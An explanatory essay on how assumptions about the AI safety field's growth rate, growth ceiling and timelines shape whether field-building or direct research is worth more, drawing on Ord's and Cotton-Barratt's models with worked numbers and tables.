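# How the assumed growth of the AI safety field shapes the choice between field-building and direct research

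## Field-building, direct research and why growth enters the choice

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Someone with a year to contribute could spend it doing safety research or running a programme that trains, say, twenty others to do it. The research might produce something useful within the year. The programme would produce no research itself, but its graduates might later do far more than the organiser could have done alone.

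Whether field-building or direct research is better depends partly on the person, but also on how many people will work on the problem in the coming years and whether the programme changes that number. Researchers have been building simple models of this choice since the mid-2010s, and the resulting advice depends heavily on how they assume the field will grow.

### Two kinds of work

Direct work, sometimes called object-level work, is research or policy work aimed at reducing AI risk itself. Field-building, also called capacity-building or, in older texts, movement building, means recruiting, training, funding and organising other people to do direct work later. The *Field-building* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, also includes founding organisations and paying to free academics from teaching. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (80,000 Hours,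 2026), a guide from a careers-advice charity, lists fellowships such as MATS (which pairs newcomers with research mentors), university groups, shared offices, conferences and grantmaking.

The simplest argument for field-building is that it brings more people into direct work. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) describes a person who could spend a little time on direct work, or use that time to get an equally talented friend into direct work for life. Recruiting the friend almost doubles the person's lifetime contribution. Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of work at the funder Coefficient Giving, calls this the naive case. It depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of equal talent. It also requires that the friend would not have joined anyway, and that enough years remain for the friend's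 work to matter. Growth and deadlines affect whether these last two conditions hold.

In practice, the line between field-building and direct research is blurry. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a research paper, but it mainly lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning systems, which gives newcomers somewhere to start. More generally, Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some early object-level research helps with fundraising and movement building, because a cause that stays abstract for too long has trouble keeping its supporters. Policy work can also build the field. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety, which was probably many policymakers' first encounter with the subject.

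Researchers who mentor also do some field-building. Redwood Research is a research organisation, but Adam Kaufman, whose career story Bergal collected, did his MATS fellowship there and then stayed on as staff. An academic can publish full time and still train dozens of students, though one with no interest in mentoring won't develop much talent. Support staff are also hard to classify. The EA Forum wiki treats making colleagues at a research group more productive as direct work, which seems right when the effect is on work already under way.

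A year of effort can be classed as field-building if it reduces risk only because other people later do work they would not otherwise have done. Many people do both field-building and research, for example by spending four days a week on research and one on mentoring, so the practical question is usually whether to move a day towards research or towards field-building. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Bergal that the two activities complement each other and that people doing object-level work should spend more of their time on capacity-building.

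The choice can be starker for organisations. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, described MATS and Redwood to Bergal as two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He found it very unclear which had worked better, and thought MATS was at least competitive. This is not a neutral survey, since Bergal chose whom to ask and Coefficient Giving funds MATS, but Shlegeris had committed his own career to Redwood's approach.

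### Stocks, flows and compound growth

A stock is a quantity at one moment, and a flow is a quantity per unit of time. The number of people in a field today is a stock. The numbers who join and leave each year are flows. If a field has 100 people in January, and 30 join and 10 leave during the year, it has 120 the next January. Those people also produce a flow of work. A hundred people working full time for a year do 100 researcher-years of work, and the total researcher-years done so far are a second stock.

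Counting people separately from work is useful because a recruit adds one person to the field immediately but adds work only over time. Someone who joins nine years before the work has to be ready contributes up to nine researcher-years by then.

The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in the field's size. A constant rate compounds because each year's increase is a percentage of a larger number. At 20% a year, 100 people become 120 after one year, 144 after two and 619 after ten. The field doubles in 3.8 years at that rate, 7.3 years at 10% and 2.1 years at 40%. Compounding also means that more of the work happens in later years. If a field does 100 researcher-years of work in its first year and grows by 20% a year, it does about 2,600 in ten years, compared with 1,000 if it didn't grow. More than a third of the 2,600 falls in the last two years.

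Estimates of the field's growth rate depend heavily on what is measured. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of accepted papers at machine learning and AI ethics venues, counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, roughly a doubling every year. The rough head counts that 80,000 Hours gives for full-time staff in 2017 and 2025 imply growth closer to 50% a year. The difference in periods probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The number of papers can grow faster than the number of people if the same people publish more, or if researchers start calling their existing line of work "safety".

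### An uncertain deadline

Safety work only helps if it is complete by a certain date, the deadline, which is usually the arrival of very capable AI. Nobody knows when the deadline is, and a person's probability distribution over the date is called their timelines. Total work is all the relevant labour that anyone does on the problem before the deadline, including work already done.

Bergal's example of recruiting a friend shows why the time remaining matters. Suppose persuading the friend takes a year, and the friend then needs a year of training before doing anything useful. With 40 years left, the recruiter does 39 years of direct work and the friend does 38, for a total of 77, compared with 40 if the recruiter had worked alone. With three years left, the two options yield the same amount of direct work. With two years left, recruiting is a mistake because it yields one year of direct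 work instead of two.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two or ten years away. Recruiting yields one year of direct work in the first case and 17 in the second, an average of nine. Going straight to research yields two years or ten, an average of six. So recruiting looks better on average, even though there is a 50% chance that it yields less direct work.

In that average, a researcher-year is equally valuable whichever deadline turns out to be real, but there are good reasons to doubt this. The relevant measure is marginal value, the difference that one more unit of work makes given everything other people will do. If 50 researchers give a 20% chance of success and 51 give 20.1%, the extra researcher adds 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for each of the first 50. One more year of work usually adds less when a lot of work is going to happen anyway.

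### Why ignorance gives logarithmic returns

How much less depends on how hard the problem is, and for AI safety nobody knows this to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) that uncertainty this large is enough to determine the rough shape of the returns.

Cotton-Barratt's argument starts from a simplified problem with a fixed, unknown difficulty D. Work achieves nothing until the total reaches D, at which point the problem is completely solved. As a rough standard, he suggests that someone has "no idea of the order of magnitude" of D if they give no range from X to 10X more than a 30% probability of containing it.

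The next step is to draw these beliefs on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 100 to 1,000 equals the distance from 1,000 to 10,000. A person this unsure has a wide, smooth curve that is close to flat over much of its width. Cotton-Barratt replaces it with a flat box. The box runs from x, the smallest amount of work that could plausibly be enough, to y, the largest amount that could plausibly be necessary. The chance that z units of work are enough is then the share of the box to the left of z:

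chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success.

Suppose the plausible range runs from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. Then 1,000 researcher-years give a 25% chance of success and 10,000 give 50%. Each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a thousand researcher-years, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 takes ten thousand. One extra researcher-year adds

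1 / (z × ln(y/x))

to the chance, which is about 1 in 9,200 when the total is 1,000 and about 1 in 92,000 when it is 10,000. Ten times the work makes the extra year worth a tenth as much.

The factor of 1/z remains under some changes to the set-up. If people have already done z units of work and failed, they learn that D is larger than z, and the formula becomes 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), which is slightly higher. If they begin with no sense of scale, their beliefs follow a power law (a Pareto distribution), and an extra unit is worth a constant divided by z.

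For someone deciding what to do this year, z has to be the total work done by the deadline, including both past and future work. An extra year of equally useful work adds one year to that total, whether it comes first or last. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses total work in this way, with an adjustment for early work being less well aimed. So researchers can't estimate the value of their own year without guessing how much work other people will do later, and therefore how fast the field will grow.

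The logarithmic approximation is less accurate when someone knows more about a problem's difficulty than the argument assumes. Some problems include a large, predictable amount of routine work, so their difficulty can't fall below a known minimum. Others have a slow but certain fallback method, which creates a spike in the probability distribution at the amount of work that method requires. Returns near the minimum or the spike aren't logarithmic.

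Another fair objection is that AI safety is a field of many problems, with no single D. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field shows the same pattern if the difficulties of its problems spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, if harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and if no single discovery matters far more than the rest. He tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and split effort evenly among the unsolved ones. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the marginal value fell by a factor of only about 1.4, whereas exactly logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, and so a wider spread of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

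The requirement that no discovery dwarfs the rest looks doubtful for AI safety, where one good idea about how to control very capable systems might be worth more than everything else combined. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, which also gives logarithmic returns. His other warning is harder to get around, because the approximation is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field, and AI safety was close to its beginning when he wrote. It seems reasonable for people who know very little to treat logarithmic returns as a default, and to distrust any advice that would reverse if returns diminished somewhat faster or slower. Cotton-Barratt says that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the recommendations he draws from his models.

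### How fast, and because of whom

Discussions of field-building often confuse how fast the field will grow with whether its growth rate depends on what people do now. Growth can be outside (economists say exogenous), meaning it happens whatever the field does now, or self-driven (endogenous), meaning it comes from the field's own past and present effort. Real fields have some of each. 80,000 Hours credits part of AI safety's growth to the general surge of interest that followed large language models, and much of the rest to recruiting and training.

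This distinction is easy to miss because growth figures don't capture it. If two fields each have 100 people and grow by 20% a year, both will have 619 people after ten years. But newcomers might join the first field because AI is in the news, while in the second every five members bring in one newcomer a year. One extra person at the start would then leave the first field with one more person after ten years, and the second with about six more. Cotton-Barratt modelled the two extremes separately, one where present work has no effect on the amount of later work and one where growth is "largely endogenous", and he thought neither was realistic.

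Both the rate and the source of the field's growth can change the advice. Most of the benefit of training people comes if the deadline is late, but a fast-growing field will already be crowded by then. A training programme leads to further recruitment if the field's existing members drive its growth, but if growth comes from outside, the programme adds at most its own graduates, who might have joined anyway.

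## Compound growth and its ceiling: the argument for recruiting first

In his 2014 article on the timing of work against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster), Ord advised putting more of the next decade's effort into recruiting, building skills and choosing priorities. More of the research on specific risks could come in later decades. His reasons were mostly qualitative, with a few rough magnitudes. But the case for recruiting depends on compound growth, so we can work out how much growth it requires and what happens when that growth stops.

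### Why research might wait

Ord's reason for delay is nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is, or how best to reduce it. He imagines someone who considers AI the largest risk and spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It might then turn out that AI wasn't the main risk, that she had picked the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. She couldn't have known this when she started, but she would have had less to guess if she had worked later. So Ord thinks that, other things being equal, a unit of work is worth more the later it is done.

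He found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools. Events since then support a discount, though they don't show whether it was tenfold. Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that large language models did not exist nine years earlier. Anyone who tailored safety research to particular AI designs in 2014 therefore probably chose the wrong ones. Research on questions that apply to many kinds of AI would have lost less value.

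Some work is worth more when done early. Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is heading the wrong way and, if so, redirecting it. If a community is training specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists, each year of delay wastes another year of training. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or better management. Someone who gets a degree at 22 has longer to use it than someone who gets it at 45. Growth work is also worth more early, since it can increase the labour available later.

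Ord compared several ways of growing. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Fundraising can grow faster, but only for a limited number of years. Movement building looks best, because some recruits recruit others. Ord expected it to bring double-digit percentage growth until the easiest people to reach had joined, and thought an early hour of it "could very well" produce a hundred extra hours of labour later.

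Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for recruits, money and political influence, because a community can redirect them if it discovers it has misjudged the problem. People with narrow training are harder to redirect, so the value of a fellowship that teaches a single research method depends partly on its organisers' guesses about which problems will matter.

One reason to start research early is that some of it has stages that must be done in order, as each storey of a skyscraper needs the one below it. Ord calls this serial depth. A research programme with six such stages of two years each must start twelve years before the deadline, however many people join later. Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other. The business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and starting early also raises the chance of working on the wrong problem.

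How much this matters depends on the time remaining. In a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from a "Top 100" group of AI researchers, it was 2050. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk from AI lay about 25 to 35 years away. This treats the median as a fixed date, but someone who gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 thinks it is as likely to arrive before 2040 as after.

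With decades to go, Ord thought it plausible that labour spent on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If this figure and the discount on early research are both measured against an hour of later research, recruiting in 2014 was about a hundred times as valuable as research in 2014. Ord doesn't do this multiplication, and he offers both figures only as plausible. He suggested that the best career advice might shift over the decades from movement building and course setting to accumulating flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

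### What a hundredfold return requires

Ord doesn't explain how he got to a hundred later hours. The simplest way is to treat the early hour as an investment. Suppose an hour of recruiting gains one hour of somebody else's time, which goes into more recruiting, and so on until the deadline is near and everyone turns to research. If the extra labour grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years the first hour has become (1 + g)^T hours. A hundredfold return needs

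g = 100^(1/T) − 1

Over 30 years, the middle of Ord's range, this is about 17% a year, which fits his expectation of double-digit growth. Over shorter periods, the annual growth rate would have to be much higher.

| Years of growth | Yearly growth needed if an hour of recruiting first gains one hour | Yearly growth needed if it first gains ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% | 8% |
| 10 | 58% | 26% |
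| 5 | 151% | 58% |

The last column shows the case of a recruiter who starts with a tenfold return by spending 200 hours persuading someone to do 2,000 hours of work, roughly one working year. This recruiter needs only another tenfold from growth.

Only growth the field generates itself counts towards these rates. If a field grows by 17% a year but half of that growth comes from outside interest in AI, an extra hour of recruiting compounds at about 8% and becomes 11 hours after 30 years instead of a hundred.

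If the whole field grows at the rate in the middle column, about 60% of its work falls in the last fifth of the period (the last six years of 30, the last two of ten, or the last one of five). This is a problem if some research has to be done in sequence, because a large field in its final year can run many projects at once but can't do six two-year stages in a row. So the faster the growth, the stronger the case for having a few people start the slow research early.

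Ord still thinks compounding can produce very large multipliers. His median date is now 2038 for transformative AI (AI that could take over if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific progress). A hundredfold return in the twelve years until then would require growth of 47% a year. That is close to the rate implied by 80,000 Hours' head counts for 2017 to 2025, but the field's own recruiting would have to cause all of that growth.

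### Early research as a means of recruiting

Ord allowed for some early research, mostly because it would help later work. A community may need to study a risk to learn whether it is credible, which is a kind of course setting. Early papers may also give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and the field could grow vastly as a result.

One reader replied in 2014 that research also affects who joins, because interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk about it. This concern seems right to me, since the hundredfold figure treats all recruited hours as equal. A recruiting campaign could bring in twice as many people as a good paper and still produce less useful work, though the effect is hard to quantify.

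Ord also warned against growing as fast as possible, since a rapid influx could make a movement noisier, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. According to the EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* page, the values might change if many people with particular interests join and slowly reorient the whole movement towards them.

He later added a reason for early research that is unrelated to recruiting. Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him that if the deadline came early, few people would be working on the problem by then, so an extra researcher would matter more. Cotton-Barratt makes this argument precise in his own models.

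In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the EA Forum, brought Ord's article back to the front page and asked whether the community had divided its resources well since 2014. His poll asked whether it should have invested more in community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One commenter thought the community lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that resources had several times been taken away from things that were producing growth. But he was wary of being very confident, because that would mean questioning "a pretty marked success". Another said she answered as she did largely because she thinks short AI timelines are less likely than the people who dominate the discussion do. A few volunteers' opinions are weak evidence about the decade, but the second comment suggests that some of the disagreement about growth comes from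 disagreement about timelines.

### How a boost brings growth forward

Ord's hundred hours come from following a single hour as it compounds. It can be easier to look at the whole field's growth curve instead. Suppose that a recruiting drive makes the field 10% larger today, and that growth is entirely self-driven. A field growing 20% a year would have reached that size anyway in about half a year. From then on, its size at any moment is what it would otherwise have been half a year later. The drive has slid the curve forward in time by

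shift = log(1 + boost) / log(1 + growth rate)

A 10% boost saves the field 0.52 years at 20% growth and 0.24 years at 50% growth. A faster-growing field would have gained those people sooner anyway, so the boost saves it less time.

Sliding the curve forward by 0.52 years means that the field skips the next 0.52 years of its old path, when it is small, and fits in an extra 0.52 years of that path just before the deadline, when it is large. So roughly

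work gained = shift × (size at the deadline − size now)

A field of 100 people with ten years left would reach 619 people at 20% annual growth. The formula multiplies the 519 added people by 0.52, which gives a gain of about 270 researcher-years. If people join steadily through each year, the field would do about 2,850 researcher-years of work without the boost. The exact gain is 10% of this, or 285. The formula's estimate is slightly low because it ignores growth during the shift.

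At 50% growth the shift is less than half as long, but the field reaches almost 5,800 people. The total is about 14,000 researcher-years and the boost adds about 1,400, again 10%. Without a ceiling, faster growth exactly offsets the shorter shift. If returns are logarithmic, the extra 10% also adds the same amount to the chance of success in both cases.

### What a ceiling changes

Now suppose the field can't grow past 1,000 people, because it runs out of suitable people or of money to pay them. Starting from 100, it reaches this ceiling after 12.6 years at 20% growth, or 5.7 years at 50%. The table gives the work done over 20 years, in researcher-years, assuming that the growth rate stays constant until the field reaches the ceiling and growth then stops abruptly.

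| Yearly growth | Ceiling | Total work | Added by 10% more people now | Added by a ceiling 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 20,500 | 2,050 (10%) | – |
| 50% | none | 820,000 | 82,000 (10%) | – |
| 20% | 1,000 people | 12,300 | 470 (3.8%) | 710 (5.8%) |
| 50% | 1,000 people | 16,500 | 210 (1.3%) | 1,420 (8.6%) |

With a ceiling, the field has 1,000 people at the deadline whatever the growth rate, so nothing makes up for the shorter shift. Raising growth from 20% to 50% cuts the gain from the boost by more than half, both in researcher-years and as a share of the total. At 50% growth, the ten extra people add about 210 researcher-years, barely more than the 200 they would add by working for 20 years without recruiting anyone. A more gradual slowdown would change these numbers, but faster growth would still reduce the gain.

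By contrast, raising the ceiling adds nothing until the field reaches the old one, so it is worth more when growth is fast and the ceiling is close. This suggests people who expect fast growth and a low ceiling should ask what sets the ceiling. If money does, finding a new funder might help more than running another introductory course. If the constraint is the number of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, training a few supervisors may be better than attracting more applicants.

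Ord makes a similar distinction. He suggests thinking of the early work as self-improvement if an effort grows for a while and then plateaus for a long time. In his example, an organisation goes from raising $10,000 a year to $1,000,000 a year. The gain is worth a lot, but it is a fixed amount each year and no longer compounds.

The no-ceiling rows can't be right for long, since a field of 100 people growing at 50% a year would have over 330,000 after 20 years. But the ceiling matters only if the field reaches it before the deadline. With a deadline five years away, even the 50% field in the table wouldn't reach 1,000 people.

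### Awareness and inclination

The forward-shift argument comes from *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which also asks what determines a movement's eventual size. Its model rates each person on awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and inclination, which is how favourably disposed they are to it, or would be if they knew more. People who are high on both scales make up the movement, and people who know a lot about it and dislike it are its opponents. As the movement grows, members spread awareness and tend to improve other people's inclination, while opponents tend to worsen it.

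Cotton-Barratt describes four ways a movement's growth can end. In saturation, the movement has enough people to do all the useful work. In collapse, people turn against it or lose interest. In controversy, nearly everyone knows about it, and some actively support it but many don't. In acceptance, supporting it becomes normal.

Under saturation or acceptance, the movement's eventual size is fixed, and recruiting only changes how soon it gets there. He imagines a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will end up with 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring all later growth forward by one day. That is worth a day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to come, or about 250 years of one person's work, so each recruit is worth about 25 years.

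In this calculation, a recruit's value in years is the number of people still to join divided by the number joining each year. A recruit is worth about 2.5 years if the movement will stop growing at 20,000 people, and about 2,500 years if it will stop at ten million. A deadline that arrives when the movement has 20,000 members has the same effect as a ceiling of 20,000. So for AI safety, a forecast of the field's size in 2060 is irrelevant to someone who expects the deadline in 2032.

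The 25-year figure also assumes that the recruit brings the entire process forward, including the background spread of awareness. Getting ten people who already see themselves as almost members to fill in a form doesn't do this, since it uses up near-members without replacing them. Cotton-Barratt would discount such recruiting by up to a factor of ten. The discount seems important for judging training programmes, because a fellowship may mostly take people who were already on their way into the field.

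### Growth that lowers the ceiling

When a movement stays controversial, recruiting can raise or lower its eventual size. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a movement of 10,000 people that is gaining 10 a day and heading for one million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once, a month's growth, but would put off 1% of everyone who might ever join, or about 10,000 people. The stunt looks worthwhile if the 1% is taken from the current membership, where it is only 100 people.

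Moving the growth curve a month earlier gains about 82,000 person-years, because 990,000 people are still to join. But the movement ends up with 10,000 fewer members, so it loses 10,000 person-years every year after it levels off. Over 20 years the loss is 200,000 person-years, more than twice the gain.

The two effects cancel out about eight years after the movement levels off. If the deadline comes before that, the stunt increases the total work done. Cotton-Barratt similarly says to favour awareness over inclination if early direct work is much more important than later work. I think people with short timelines should still care about their reputation. He also says that inclination is especially important when the direct work needs political consensus, and a small group without opponents may shift policy more than a larger group with vocal ones. Much of AI safety depends on governments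 and companies, and a stunt can lose their goodwill within weeks.

Small shifts in attitude can change the ceiling a lot. Cotton-Barratt supposes that inclination follows a bell curve in a population of about a billion, and that only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average ever join, which gives 72,000 people. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds 35,000, an increase of almost half. These figures depend on the extreme tail of an assumed bell curve, so they are more useful as a reason to care about inclination than as a forecast.

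### An estimate from 2015 and the slowdown that followed

Cotton-Barratt also applied the method to effective altruism, the movement that supplied many of AI safety's early researchers and funders. He assumed that it had 3,000 members, that 10 people joined each day, and that each member did $5,000 of direct work a year, including donations. His median guess was that the movement would eventually do $3 billion of direct work a year, but he gave a 10% chance to $50 billion or more, which raised the average to about $10 billion.

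One new member would bring this forward by a tenth of a day. He cut that to a fortieth of a day, because becoming a member takes several steps. This made each recruit worth $700,000 of direct work, which he reduced to $300,000 because future work is worth less and some people would have done something useful anyway. He said the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", and that he'd be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Most of the $700,000 comes from the chance that the movement becomes enormous. Using the median instead of the average would lower it to about $200,000.

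Growth then slowed. In *What caused EA movement growth to slow down?*, a 2019 Forum discussion, an early member estimated that the movement had nearly doubled every year at first. Peter Hurford, who had compiled growth figures, replied that growth was slowing but hadn't stopped. He thought a deliberate policy of spreading the ideas slowly and accurately could explain most of the slowdown. Another commenter hoped this was the reason, but worried that the movement was nearing saturation on an S-shaped curve.

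*Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?* argued more strongly that growth had stalled. Web searches for the movement's name rose quickly from 2013, peaked in 2017 and then fell back to about their 2015 level, even though several organisations were trying to grow the movement. According to the follow-up, *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, some measures kept rising, including donations to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, excluding those from its largest funder. It also said that effective altruism had become less of a mass movement because it had shifted from encouraging donations to looking for talented staff.

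Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income, shows how much a slowdown in growth matters. Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that its membership had roughly doubled each year. Ord, who launched it with Will MacAskill in 2009, says that more than 10,000 people have now joined. That is an impressive result of two founders' work, and averages about 65% growth a year over 17 years. If membership had doubled every year from the two founders in 2009, it would now be over 260,000.

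This history is a reason to be wary of assuming that early growth rates will continue, though it doesn't show that effective altruism hit a ceiling. A movement that chooses to grow slowly can have the same growth curve as one that has run out of willing people. Recruiting is worth much more in the first case, because there are still willing people to recruit.

### When direct work comes first

In Cotton-Barratt's model, direct work beats recruiting when a movement has already done most of its growing or will never get large. The case for direct work is also stronger if work done soon is worth more than work done later, or if something outside the movement drives most of its growth. Even if a field needs more recruiters, someone who is a much better researcher than recruiter should probably do research.

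Cotton-Barratt made an exception for existential risk. Global poverty already had proven charities, so a lack of direct work wasn't holding back the movement's growth and a few more resources could go to recruiting. But he thought attention to existential risk was growing slowly because the area had too little credible direct work to show people. One of the best ways to recruit was therefore to do research that clearly helped and to set out an agenda for more. He added that a paper's value as a demonstration probably mattered more than its immediate effect on the risk.

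In 2015, an AI safety paper could itself attract people to the field, so recruiting and research were less distinct. Advice to build the field first could lead to the same paper as advice to do research first, although a researcher trying to attract newcomers would choose a topic that was easy to explain and build on. It is less clear that this still applies. More than a thousand safety papers were accepted in 2025, so a newcomer has plenty of credible work to look at, and the next paper probably does less to attract people than the first few did.

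In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt said he had left out an important drawback of growth. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so a movement twice the size might produce much less than twice the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem, so the best community might include as many as possible of the people who are very well placed to help and few others. For some problems that could be quite a small group, and a field can then grow past its most useful size.

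## Growth from outside and growth from present effort: Cotton-Barratt's two models

In arguing for recruiting first, Ord put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. If AI comes much sooner, many of the recruits will arrive too late, and the few people already doing research will have made up a large part of the whole effort. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report *Allocating risk mitigation across time* quantifies this possibility by comparing a unit of work aimed at early AI with one aimed at late AI under two assumptions: that present work has no effect on how much work follows, and that it drives all later growth. With the median estimates he collected, early AI is the better target by a factor of about three under the first assumption, while late AI is better by a factor of about one and a half under the second.

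### The soon problem and the later problem

The soon problem, S, is AI safety if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. The later problem, L, is AI safety if it takes 20 to 70 years. Cotton-Barratt leaves out longer timelines because present work probably matters less for them. He drew the line at 20 years because he guessed that the best strategies start to differ around that point, and anyone who disagrees can move it without changing the formulas.

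If AI is 40 years away, it can make sense to encourage students to consider careers in AI safety, even though this might take decades to pay off. If it is ten years away, it makes more sense to look for solutions now, and to guess what kind of AI will arrive so that the work solves at least some cases. When a reader in the forum discussion *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time* asked what work aimed at AI arriving soon looks like, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, working on ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI systems can learn them easily. He added that all of these could prove useless.

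### If later work comes regardless

Suppose other people will do the same amount of work whatever anyone does today. The value v of an extra unit of work on a problem is then the probability p of facing that problem, multiplied by the chance that the unit solves it. Under logarithmic returns, that chance is a constant divided by r, the total work on the problem by its deadline. Because present work may be badly aimed, Cotton-Barratt also multiplies by n, the relevance of a unit done now compared with one done just before AI arrives. So for each problem

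v = p × n × constant / r

and dividing one value by the other gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last fraction has L on top because a unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. If AI comes late, people will have had several more decades to work on safety, in a richer world that may pay more attention to it, so r(L) is probably much larger than r(S).

The constant cancels if people are equally unsure how hard the two problems are. Cotton-Barratt keeps it in his appendix, where it depends on how many orders of magnitude the plausible difficulties span. Even if they spanned three orders for one problem and six for the other, the answer would change by only a factor of two.

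### If present work drives later work

Now suppose that work on each problem attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially until the deadline. Adding 1% to all the work done so far then leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. If people have done h units of work so far, one more unit raises the final total by a fraction 1/h. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total is. So v = p × constant / h, and

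v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Suppose each problem has had 100 researcher-years of work and someone adds one more. If the total for the sooner problem would have been 1,000, it becomes 1,010. If the total for the later one would have been 10,000, it becomes 10,100. The extra year leads to ten times as much added work on the later problem, but each added year there is worth a tenth as much.

The formula therefore includes neither the deadline nor the growth rate, so the advice is the same whether the field is growing at 5% or 50%. (The appendix does include a ratio of growth rates, in case one problem is easier to build support for than another, but Cotton-Barratt expects this ratio to be close to one.) Nearsightedness doesn't affect the advice either, because the model counts only the effects of growth.

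### The estimates and where they flip

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Only the probability estimates followed a discussion. The last two columns of the table show how high each ratio must be for soon work to be the better choice when the other ratios are at their medians.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range | Threshold with outside growth | Threshold with self-driven growth |
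|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 | 0.45 | – |
| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 | 3.0 | – |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 3 | 1–10 | – | 4.5 |

With outside growth, the medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work done soon is worth about three times as much as a unit done later. With self-driven growth, they give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so a unit of later work is worth about one and a half times as much as one done soon.

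The outside-growth result is the more robust of the two. If we change one ratio at a time, only the lowest estimate of total work reverses it. The self-driven result reverses under two of the five estimates of work done so far (6.5 and 10), or if early AI is more than a third as likely as late AI. A factor of two from the difficulty constant could also reverse it.

A few guesses from colleagues at one institute are a weak basis for either number. Cotton-Barratt warns that switching from one person's estimates to another's might change the conclusion from definitely preferring work done soon to definitely preferring work done later. The Future of Life Institute's *ai researcher owen cotton barratt* page describes his project to improve on such estimates, partly by examining how well people in the past predicted what would help with coming challenges.

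The probabilities have likely changed most since 2015, when Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought late AI much more likely. Ord's current median of 2038 puts more than half the probability within the next 20 years, so p(S)/p(L) is greater than one. At a ratio of exactly one, with the other medians unchanged, the two models give 15 and 3, so both favour soon work.

But a 20-year window is now too wide to be much use, since it groups a 2028 deadline with a 2045 one. Ord also thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. If "soon" means the next five years and "later" means any time after, his probability ratio is 0.25, almost the same as the 2015 median. The other ratios would need new estimates, because they also depend on where "soon" ends. So the models can still lead to different conclusions for people with short timelines, but the choice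 is between the next few years and the 2030s or beyond.

### What growth the estimates imply

The respondents didn't give growth rates, but we can get a rough idea of what their estimates of total work imply. As an illustration, put the soon deadline at 10 years and the later one at 45, the midpoints of the two windows, and ignore work done before 2015. If the field grows continuously at a rate g, then

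r(L)/r(S) = (e^(45g) − 1) / (e^(10g) − 1)

| Estimate of r(L)/r(S) | Implied growth per year | v(S)/v(L) with outside growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −12% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 7% | 6.6 |
| 30 | 8% | 9.9 |

Growth of 10% a year would give a ratio of about 52, well above the highest estimate, and would make soon work worth 17 times as much as later work. (The ratio is 45 if growth compounds once a year instead of continuously.) These implied rates look low. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that makes a similar comparison for today's timelines, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. The head counts for AI safety since 2017 imply growth closer to 50%.

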